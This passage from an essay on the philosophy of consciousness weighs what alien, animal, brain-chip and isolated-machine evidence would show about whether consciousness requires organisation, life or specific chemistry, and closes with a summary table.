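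If aliens had no ideas like that of an afterlife, that would tell us very little about whether they are conscious. Dogs and babies don't discuss the afterlife, but we don't conclude that they feel nothing. Schwitzgebel also lists as a feature of consciousness that it seems impossible to reduce to anything physical, so that we can imagine it in a ghost. If every conscious being had to find its experience puzzling in this way, it would be odd for a thoughtful conscious species never to mention it. But we don't know that this feature is essential, and aliens might have vivid experiences without finding them strange.

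If we concluded that the aliens were conscious, we would know that consciousness doesn't require nerve cells like ours. If their molecules were different too, we would also know that it doesn't require Earth's chemistry. An isolated machine with the same ideas could help us decide whether consciousness requires life, but a biological naturalist has the most reason to distrust the test when it is applied to a machine.

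### What each result would favour

The machines and chips in the table are assumed not to be alive and to work by calculation, without brain-like chemical signals. Each result favours a constraint only if the assumption in the last column is true.

| Evidence | A positive result would favour | A negative result would favour | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers of pain or other experience in octopuses and insects | A broad requirement on organisation over a humanlike brain layout; it wouldn't separate organisation from life, electrochemical signalling or Earth's chemistry | Stricter requirements on organisation, but only slightly | What goes with experience in humans also goes with it in brains that evolved separately |
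| Chip test: the person notices no loss | Organisation over metabolism, chemical signalling or specific chemistry, at least in the replaced parts | If many good chips failed, something they lacked, such as chemical signals or the right timing | Introspection stays accurate when it depends on signals from a chip |
| Brain-linking with a machine: the person has experiences through it | Organisation over life or specific chemistry | Almost nothing, since the link may be faulty | The machine contributes the experience, and the human brain doesn't supply what is missing |
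| Untaught ideas about consciousness in an isolated machine | Organisation over life or specific chemistry | Whatever the machine lacks, but only weakly | Only conscious beings develop such ideas without being taught |
| Untaught ideas about consciousness in a living alien with another chemistry and no neurons | Organisation or life over Earth's chemistry or neurons, but neither of the first two over the other | Almost nothing, since conscious beings may lack these ideas | The same, and our translation is correct |
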